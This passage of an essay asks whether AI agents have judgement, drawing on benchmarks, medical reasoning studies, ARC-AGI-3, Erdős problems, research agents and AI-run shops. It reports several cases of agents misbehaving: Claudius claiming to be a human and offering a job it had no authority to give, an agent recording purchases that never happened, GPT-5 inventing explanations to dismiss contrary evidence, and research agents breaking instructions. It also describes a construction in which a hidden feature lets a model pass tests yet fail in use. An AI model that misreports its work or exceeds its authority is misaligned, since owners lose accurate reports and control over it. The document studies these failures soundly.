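François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a similar distinction for machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Given the same prior knowledge and experience, a more intelligent system gains more skill across some range of new tasks. Its success counts for more when those tasks are harder to infer from earlier ones. If one trainee learns to fill in customs forms correctly after twenty examples and another needs twenty thousand, they may end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this measure.

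Chollet's complaint about ordinary benchmarks is that developers can "buy" skill. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, or they can train it on more data, and neither need improve its handling of anything else. He separates three grades of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones:

- *Local* generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as reading a receipt in handwriting the system has never processed.
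- *Broad* generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's makers didn't foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee.
- *Extreme* generalisation covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems had only local generalisation. That is no longer true of the best systems, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles he introduced that year. But a high score on the puzzles may not establish as much as he hoped. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence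 but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

### Whether judgement requires caring about the outcome

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought judgment requires much more than efficient learning. In his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation computers excel at, and "judgment" for dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He expected AI to produce reckoning systems that would change the world, but thought nothing in the field came close to building a system with judgment.

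"Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, and doesn't exclude caring. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's book on the subject at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Smith held that a system must be able to tell right from wrong and that the difference must matter to it, whereas nothing matters to today's computers. One of his two great fears was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment. Mitchell believes Smith's assessment of AI is still correct, and she counts mathematics medals and fluent conversation as achievements of reckoning.

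This is a demanding standard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls Smith's conception highly idealised and argues that it gives less clear guidance than he thought on when to use AI. Many accountants check invoices competently without feeling any commitment to the world. It is also unclear what observation could show that an outcome matters to a machine. The shop owner needs to know whether the agent will stop before paying a thief, so a definition based on what the agent does is more useful here than one based on what it cares about.

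### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

These accounts partly talk past each other because they concern different cases. People often call all of the following unfamiliar, but they make different demands on an agent:

- *A new problem with a checkable answer.* Parliament introduces a tax relief that has never existed before, and the agent has to work out how much of it the shop can claim. An accountant who studies the law can say whether the figure is right.
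- *A familiar task with one decisive changed detail.* The supplier's invoice has a new account number. The agent could easily deal with the change if it noticed that the change mattered.
- *A case where it is unclear what would count as success.* A customer of twenty years owes the shop $3,000, has just lost her job and asks for another six months. The agent has to weigh the shop's cash against her loyalty and the owner's good name, and two good accountants might advise different things.

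Chollet's definition fits new problems best. New problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, because a program can mark the answers. They usually look new, so an agent has some warning that its normal method may not work.

Altered tasks come with no such warning. They require determinative judgement and the kind of understanding that separates the farmer from the gardener. A tester can mark them automatically too, but must know which details would change the right action and check that the altered version has a different answer.

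Open-ended cases, such as the customer's debt, require something closer to reflective judgement, because the agent must first settle on a standard to meet. Smith's insistence on commitment is also most plausible in these cases, since someone who doesn't care about the customer or the shop might overlook what is at stake. A benchmark that includes them needs either an answer key that many experts would dispute or a panel of reviewers who may disagree for good reasons.

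An agent may handle one kind of unfamiliar situation well and another badly. For example, it could solve a mathematical problem that no one had solved before and still pay a fraudulent invoice.

### How a test can pass an agent without judgement

Suppose two agents, A and B, each get 97% of routine bookkeeping cases right. On unfamiliar cases A gets 80% and B only 10%. If a share u of the cases is unfamiliar, an agent's expected score is

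(1 − u) × routine score + u × unfamiliar score.

The routine part is the same for both agents, so the difference between them is u × (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.7u. Test-writers tend to collect typical cases, so suppose that only ten items in a 500-item test (2%) are unfamiliar, while 10% of the cases in real use are.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 97% | 97% | 0 |
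| Unfamiliar cases | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Test with 2% unfamiliar | 96.7% | 95.3% | 1.4 points |
| Real work with 10% unfamiliar | 95.3% | 88.3% | 7 points |

On the test, A is ahead of B by about seven questions out of 500. That lead is roughly the size of the sampling error, and B would do at least as well as A about one time in eight. A buyer who saw both scores would reasonably treat the agents as equals and buy the cheaper one.

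In use, B makes 117 mistakes per thousand cases and A makes 47. If the owner needs an agent to be right more than 90% of the time, both meet that standard on the test, but only A meets it in the shop.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends on the share of unfamiliar cases in real use, which few users have measured. *Surpassing Ourselves*, a book about expertise, remarks informally that doctors often describe five or ten per cent of their cases as challenging, though a challenging case need not be unfamiliar. If 5% of real cases were unfamiliar, the difference between the agents in real work would be 3.5 percentage points. Agents that differed less would be even harder to tell apart on the test. If B got 60% of unfamiliar cases right, for example, it would trail A by only two questions out of 500.

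### How shortcut learning produces such an agent

Agent B is less contrived than it may seem. A system can be right 97% of the time without learning anything about bookkeeping, because training rewards whatever gets the right answers on the training cases, and there is often an easier way to get them than the one the developers had in mind. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose every foreign supplier in the training data billed in a foreign currency. The agent could learn to apply the foreign tax rules whenever it found a foreign currency, without learning anything about where suppliers are based. It would then pass any test made from the same collection of invoices, but fail when a Canadian supplier started billing in US dollars.

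Chollet gives image recognition as a real example, where systems have relied on surface features such as texture. He also describes a hypothetical program that succeeds despite having learned very little. It stores every situation it has encountered with a suitable action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game. More data would improve its play but not its ability to deal with situations unlike those it has stored.

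OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 came close to this. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

A recent theorem makes the problem exact. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, start with a sound model that gives each case x a score s(x). They then construct a second model with the score

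s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x),

where v is a feature that equals zero in every case the testers could draw, and W is a large number. On the test the extra term vanishes, so the two models give identical answers with identical confidence, and no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish them. In use, v sometimes equals one, and the second model goes wrong. For the shop, v might be "foreign supplier who bills in dollars".

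Shakhovska and colleagues present this as proof that such pairs exist, and don't claim that deployed models are typically like the second one. They conclude that testers must also examine how a model reaches its decisions, which outside testers can't do when a company shows them only the outputs. A tester who suspects what v is can instead add a few dollar invoices from Canada. This changes the range of cases, and the two models then give different answers. The theorem is therefore most worrying for features that no one has thought of.

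### Whether better tests solve the problem

Including more unfamiliar items would make the difference between the two agents in the example clear. If half of the 500 items were unfamiliar, A would score 88.5% and B 53.5%. But testers may not need more items. Of the ten unfamiliar items in the original test, A would get about eight right and B about one, and the chance of B matching A is less than one in a thousand. Averaging those ten items with 490 routine ones hid this difference. A test report should therefore give separate scores for routine and unfamiliar items, so that buyers can weight them by the share of unfamiliar cases in their own work.

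This answers much of the objection to finite tests, but it depends on testers knowing what is unfamiliar to a given agent. Chollet wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare the system for them. Outsiders can seldom be sure of this when a language model has been trained on a large part of the internet, and a task is no longer unfamiliar once it has leaked into the training data.

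Testers can also include only the kinds of surprise they can imagine. Mitchell recalls a children's book that the AI researcher Deb Raji and her colleagues used in a paper about benchmarks. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms he comes to a door marked "Everything Else", opens it and finds himself outside.

Society lets people practise medicine and law after passing exams that are also finite. One reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard is that most human candidates have supervised practice behind them. Chollet adds a reason that applies even without that practice. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a chess program can play well without such an ability. Similarly, an accountancy student has time to work through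 perhaps a few thousand problems, and so has to generalise to pass, while a model may have trained on close copies of most of the exam.

That difference is one of degree. People can also become very skilled without much understanding, as Hatano and Inagaki's routine experts do, and a licence doesn't rule this out. Models have trained on many human accounts of unusual cases, so they have some of the shared background. A stricter test for agents is still justified because examiners have long experience of what a pass means for a person and very little of what it means for a particular agent.

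### Whether judgement is more than wide competence

A sceptic might say that the word "judgement" adds nothing here. Chollet quotes a summary by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this view, agent B performs well over a narrower range than A but isn't missing a separate faculty, and talking about judgement makes an ordinary gap in its coverage sound mysterious.

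The sceptic would give a buyer nearly the same advice as everyone else, which is to test the agent on a wider range of cases. The views differ on what the buyer could infer from a good result. If judgement is a distinct ability, an agent that catches altered invoices probably also has the ability to catch altered prescriptions. If it is only coverage, success with invoices is little guide to prescriptions, and each field needs its own tests.

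Researchers could test whether judgement is a distinct ability by giving altered cases from several unrelated fields to agents that score equally on routine work. If it is distinct, the agents should rank similarly in each field. The ranking should also remain after researchers control for the agents' general ability. If it doesn't, judgement would be another label like "reasoning" and "knowledge", which benchmarks have so far failed to separate.

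Retraining would provide a second kind of evidence. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of invoices with changed bank details. If the agent then catches those changes but still misses changed delivery addresses, the training has added skill at one task without the ability to generalize, a distinction Chollet draws. Researchers could also invent a tax code for an imaginary country, so that no agent could have trained on it, and count how many worked examples each agent needs before it can handle the exceptions.

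Neither experiment would refute Smith, because an agent could pass both without anything mattering to it. His warning about relying on such systems is easier to test, because it implies that they will do badly when a decision calls for commitment to the people involved. Researchers could compare agents with experienced accountants on open-ended cases like the customer's debt, then track the customers and shops for several years. If the agents did as well as the accountants, Smith could still deny that they had judgement, but the shop owner would have little reason to avoid using them.

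## Experiments with altered, new and open-ended problems

Researchers have tested AI systems on all three kinds of unfamiliar case: familiar tasks with one decisive detail changed, new problems with checkable answers, and cases where it is unclear what counts as success. The results are evidence about the third premise of the argument from verified competence, that an agent's ability extends to the situations where people will use it. But the experiments on altered tasks are mostly medical and used models from 2024 and 2025, while those on new problems used some of the strongest agents of autumn 2026.

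### Exam questions with the right answer removed

In a 2025 study for *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and her colleagues at Stanford altered exam questions by removing the answer that a well-prepared candidate would expect. Bedi explains in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* that most models had struggled with administrative work and with supporting doctors' decisions in her team's earlier tests. The team suspected that these tasks needed more than matching a case to a familiar pattern.

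Researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then checked the altered questions and kept the 68 in which the new option was the only correct answer, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

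Suppose a question describes crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm, and offers heart attack, shingles, gallstones and a cracked rib as answers. The altered version replaces "heart attack" with "none of the other answers." A doctor who knew the original answer can still get the new one by ruling out the other three. A model that has only learned to connect the description with the words "heart attack" may pick the closest remaining diagnosis instead.

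PCMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models the researchers tested as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong (9%), ChatGPT 18 (26%) and Llama 26 (38%). These figures may count only the extra errors caused by altering the questions, in which case the total number of wrong answers would be higher.

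The study compared the models' scores with their own results on the original questions, not with doctors' scores. This makes the drop harder to interpret, because an option like "none of the other answers" can also mislead people who know the subject. The patient, diagnosis and treatment stay the same and only the answer options change, so the drop is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than it first seems. It does suggest that some of the models' exam success depended on recognising the expected answer. Scores fell much less for DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, than for Llama, which doesn't.

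### Questions that punish habit

The supplier's invoice with a new account number is more like a question whose facts have been changed so that the usual answer is wrong. Psychologists have studied how people handle such questions since the 1940s, when Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. The first several puzzles could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42. The right answer is 28 − 3, but many people who had practised the longer method couldn't find it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

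Kim and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2025 with medical questions that punish habitual answers. *MedEinst* (2026) continues this line of work with cases in which one key piece of evidence rules out the diagnosis that the rest of the description suggests. It examines the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B and sorts their failures into three groups:

- The model never mentions the key evidence.
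- The model mentions it but settles on the most likely diagnosis anyway, without seriously trying to rule that diagnosis out.
- The model makes up a mechanism that would reconcile the evidence with the wrong diagnosis. More advanced models such as GPT-5 did this.

A bookkeeping agent could fail in the same ways. It might overlook the new account number, mention it but pay anyway, or pay after writing that the supplier has presumably changed banks. An owner who reads the agent's explanations would find the third failure hardest to catch, because the explanation shows that the agent noticed the change and gives a plausible reason to ignore it.

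This classification relies on the reasoning that models display, which may not be what produced the answer. The paper also uses the groups to argue for its own diagnostic system, which has separate components for evidence that a model misses and evidence that it dismisses. But the third group gives a good reason not to assume that more capable models will simply make fewer of the same kinds of mistakes.

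### Changing an opinion by the right amount

Many judgements are about how much a new fact should matter. Probability theory has an exact rule for this:

odds after = odds before × P(fact | hypothesis true) / P(fact | hypothesis false).

If a doctor puts the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A finding that is four times as common in patients with a clot as in those without one raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. But nobody has measured these frequencies for most combinations of findings, so doctors have to estimate from experience how much a combination changes the odds.

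A script concordance test measures how well they do it. The candidate reads about a patient who is short of breath, considers a blood clot, and then learns that the patient has just got off a long flight. The usual scale runs from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). There is no answer key in the ordinary sense. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same question, and each answer earns

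credit = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most popular answer.

If nine of 15 panellists choose +1 and six choose +2, a candidate gets one point for +1, two thirds of a point for +2 and nothing for any other answer. Unlike ordinary multiple-choice marking, this scoring allows for reasonable disagreement.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave language models such a test. Their benchmark has 750 questions from ten international collections, nine of them newly released, according to PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often did worse than senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training). AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers attributed this to overconfidence.

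On this scale, an overconfident candidate can get the direction right every time and still lose marks. In the example above, a model that always answers +2 when a fact supports the diagnosis gets two thirds of a point. A candidate who judges the facts no better but never uses the ends of the scale could score well. Part of the models' deficit may therefore come from how they use the scale.

The script concordance test seems to measure something that medical exams don't. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored below the older GPT-4o on this test, although it did better on other medical benchmarks. If the test measured only medical knowledge or general ability, o1-preview should have scored higher on it too.

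*LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a different test, in which researchers gave newer models 29 cases and followed each from the first list of possible diagnoses through to treatment. The 21 models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. Overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. The models were very good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but weak at the start of a case, when they had little information. People who consulted chatbots in the randomised trial of medical advice also had trouble at this early stage.

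Other evidence favours the models. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that an advanced model outperformed physicians on a range of clinical reasoning tasks in one study, though the researchers warned against letting such systems practise medicine on their own. "Clinical reasoning" evidently covers several abilities, and a hospital that wants an agent to take patients' first calls would learn little from its record on completed case files.

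### Games without instructions

AI systems have improved very quickly on new problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking, turn-based games played on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by pressing buttons and watching what happens, then plan how to win. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

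The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. People can solve every game, but not every person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

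The difference between Astra's two scores comes from what the harness lets the model remember. OpenAI had investigated this in July with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and gradually lost the early moves from which it could have learned the rules.

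OpenAI changed both settings, so that its own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran Astra both ways itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Each row of the table is a different setting for how much the model reasons:

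| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With better memory, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above the same model's best result in the Standard harness. The article also acknowledges that The Next Web's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

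The Next Web's title overstates the case, however. Sol also ran with preserved reasoning and summaries in OpenAI's experiment, but reached only 38.3%. The two sets of games differ, so the comparison is rough, but a good harness clearly wasn't enough to solve the games. The results suggest that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, and that the Standard harness partly tests whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its lost reasoning. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage that too. Both results matter to a buyer, because an agent that loses its reasoning between steps may do far worse at a new task than the same model with its reasoning kept.

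At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines, because even a system that solved a game might need far more trial and error than a person. In another harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built tools as it learned. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened.

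This is strong evidence of what Chollet meant by acquiring skill in a new task, but it has two limits that matter to a shop owner. First, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent how complex and open-ended the real world is. A player who guesses wrong usually finds out within a few moves, whereas a bookkeeper who pays a thief may not find out until the real supplier complains. Second, the format had been public since March, so a developer could have trained a model on similar games. Some of the improvement since then might come from practice at this type of puzzle.

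### Unsolved mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem is safer from memorisation because there is no answer to remember. The research group Epoch AI has built a benchmark from open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe choosing 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who keeps the public list of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

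The agent must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks every step. It gets one try per problem, which ends once it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It has a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access.

In the first results, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives, a pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more:

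| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts cost less on their own, but nobody knew in advance which attempts would succeed.

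Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from outside Epoch, with or without AI, so it isn't any model's score. But many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October. Bloom had estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August.

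The benchmark may also understate what agents can do, because it requires a formal proof as well as an idea. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the solution relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean.

These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat what is in their training data, but they give an owner less evidence about reliability. A mathematician can use an agent that fails 97% of the time, because the checker rejects the failures and the only loss is the money spent on them. But a shop has no program that rejects every wrong tax return before it goes out. The checker also determines when the work is finished, so the agent never has to judge whether a result is good enough.

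### Research that no program can mark

Most research requires that judgement. A scientist who tests six ideas without success must decide whether the question has no answer or the tests were too weak. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how agents handle such decisions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one or two of the paper's authors graded its work as conference reviewers would.

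Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Writing papers with AI is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that get in. If each had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance about 88% of the time. Unlike conference reviewers, the original authors had spent months on the question they were judging.

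One question was about the "personas" that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and separate credit for experiments on rented computers. It could read the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

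The agents handled the engineering well. Without human help, they surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault that a person had to fix was a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, and found a few minor results interesting. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detection agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected all of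 them, and spent the rest of the week on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap."

The two agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, even when the problem was a fatal flaw in the data. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent. They also broke plain instructions, for example by exceeding the page limit. To their credit, they didn't fake success, and they withdrew their ambitious early claims when the experiments failed.

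Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the first harness had caused the poor results. Sol found a real dataset, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too weak and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

This study covers only two papers, too few to establish how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Several of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also disagree with some of their co-authors about whether to describe the failure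 as poor judgement, lack of creativity or getting locked into an idea. None of this makes the papers look better than they were, and the group has published what it can of the evidence so that others can check. The researchers plan to repeat the work with stronger models.

An agent that writes a cash-flow forecast could make the same mistake as the detection agent. If its first few methods fit last year's sales badly, it may tell the owner that nobody can predict sales, when it should have asked for two more years of records.

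### Running a real shop

Running a shop presents an agent with altered, new and open-ended problems, as well as customers who may try to trick it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put an Anthropic model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Claudius lost money, sold metal cubes at a large loss when staff talked it into discounts, and at one point claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

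Anthropic's second report under the same title (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could also see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic made the changes together, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the better model, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes.

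One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. In the first phase, it had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it had to research both before answering, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates more realistic. A checklist like this makes an unfamiliar request more familiar.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, as reviewers often do when they are similar to the agent they review.

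The agents still failed in situations that nobody had planned for. An employee offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents thought this was a clever way to buy in bulk and were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered is below California's minimum wage. As with the altered invoice, each request looked like ordinary business, but one fact outside it made the obvious response wrong.

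Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine. IntuitionLabs reports that some models build up a substantial net worth over a simulated year. The real shop, by contrast, lost money at first and did better only with new tools, new instructions and a lot of human help. People stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agents had trouble with customers. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far" and that the real shop exposed its agents to a much wider variety of surprises.

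The agents have continued to improve. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that in June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think people could do much better at running the office vending machine. Petersson has a company to promote, but *Fortune* magazine's staff had just tested a similar agent themselves. About 25 of them asked it to buy things for a conference and tried to trick it. It turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that it resisted manipulation better than Claudius had. But it couldn't handle the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

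Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. The founders gave Luna $100,000, a lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Within weeks the shop had lost about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. In September a local reporter described a shop with no customers that was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

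Axel Backlund, the other founder, offers an explanation in *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Luna can buy stock, set prices and find staff, but turning a profit may need "a strategic element" beyond those separate tasks. Luna's memory is also a problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

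No human manager was given the same budget and street for comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first months. The founders also say they opened the shop to learn what agents can do, not to make a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the founders' café in Stockholm, which another agent manages, started well, but two weeks is a short time and many of the customers may have come out of curiosity. The shops are best treated as detailed case studies, which can show how an agent fails but not how often.

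### What agents can handle now

The best agents can now handle many new problems with checkable answers, an ability they gained within a year. In the Standard harness, the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, and in the autumn agents solved some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A shop owner could reasonably expect such an agent to calculate a tax relief that Parliament has just introduced, provided somebody checks the figure.

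Altered cases are harder to assess, because the experiments stop at models from 2025. Reasoning models did better than others when the expected answer was missing, so newer ones may do better still. But GPT-5 invented explanations for inconvenient evidence, which suggests that reasoning can also help a model dismiss a warning sign. Until someone repeats these tests with current agents, Astra's success with unfamiliar games is a poor reason to let it approve invoices. Unlike a game without instructions, which is obviously new, an altered invoice looks like the ones before it.

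On open-ended work, agents used to fail at the individual steps. They now complete most of them but choose badly between them. Claudius went from losing money to usually making it in about six months, though with people on hand to rescue it. In the summer of 2026, agents could run a week of experiments but could not recognise that they had run the wrong ones. This is the thinnest part of the evidence, covering two research questions and a few shops, and it is also where a newer model could change the findings fastest.

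## Knowing when to stop, and staying within the task

The last premise of the argument from verified competence is that the agent recognises cases beyond its competence and uses its abilities only as intended. If a bookkeeping agent can't tell whether a supplier's new account number is fraudulent, it does no harm by holding the payment and asking the owner. Handing a case to a person in this way is called escalation. But recognising the problem doesn't help if the agent pays anyway, or logs in to the supplier's email to settle the matter. The agent therefore needs to recognise its limits and stay within its task, and evidence that it does one isn't evidence that it does the other.

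### Calibration and selective answering

An agent is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the invoices it is 80% sure it recorded correctly, about 80% should be correct. Calibration alone may not help much, though. An agent that gets 90% of invoices right and claims 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the owner decide which ones to check.

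The owner needs the agent to be good at *selective answering*, which means handling the cases it is likely to get right and escalating the others. Testers can measure this with two numbers, the share of cases the agent handles and its error rate on those cases. Suppose an agent would get 100 out of 1,000 invoices wrong if it handled them all:

| Invoices escalated | Errors avoided | Share handled | Error rate on those handled |
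|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| The 100 it is least sure of | 60 | 90% | 4.4% |
| The 300 it is least sure of | 90 | 70% | 1.4% |
| 100 chosen at random | 10 | 90% | 10% |

An agent's error rate means little unless we also know what share of cases it handles itself. An agent that escalates every case makes no errors but saves no work, and any agent whose confidence is at all informative can lower its error rate by escalating more of the cases it is least sure about.

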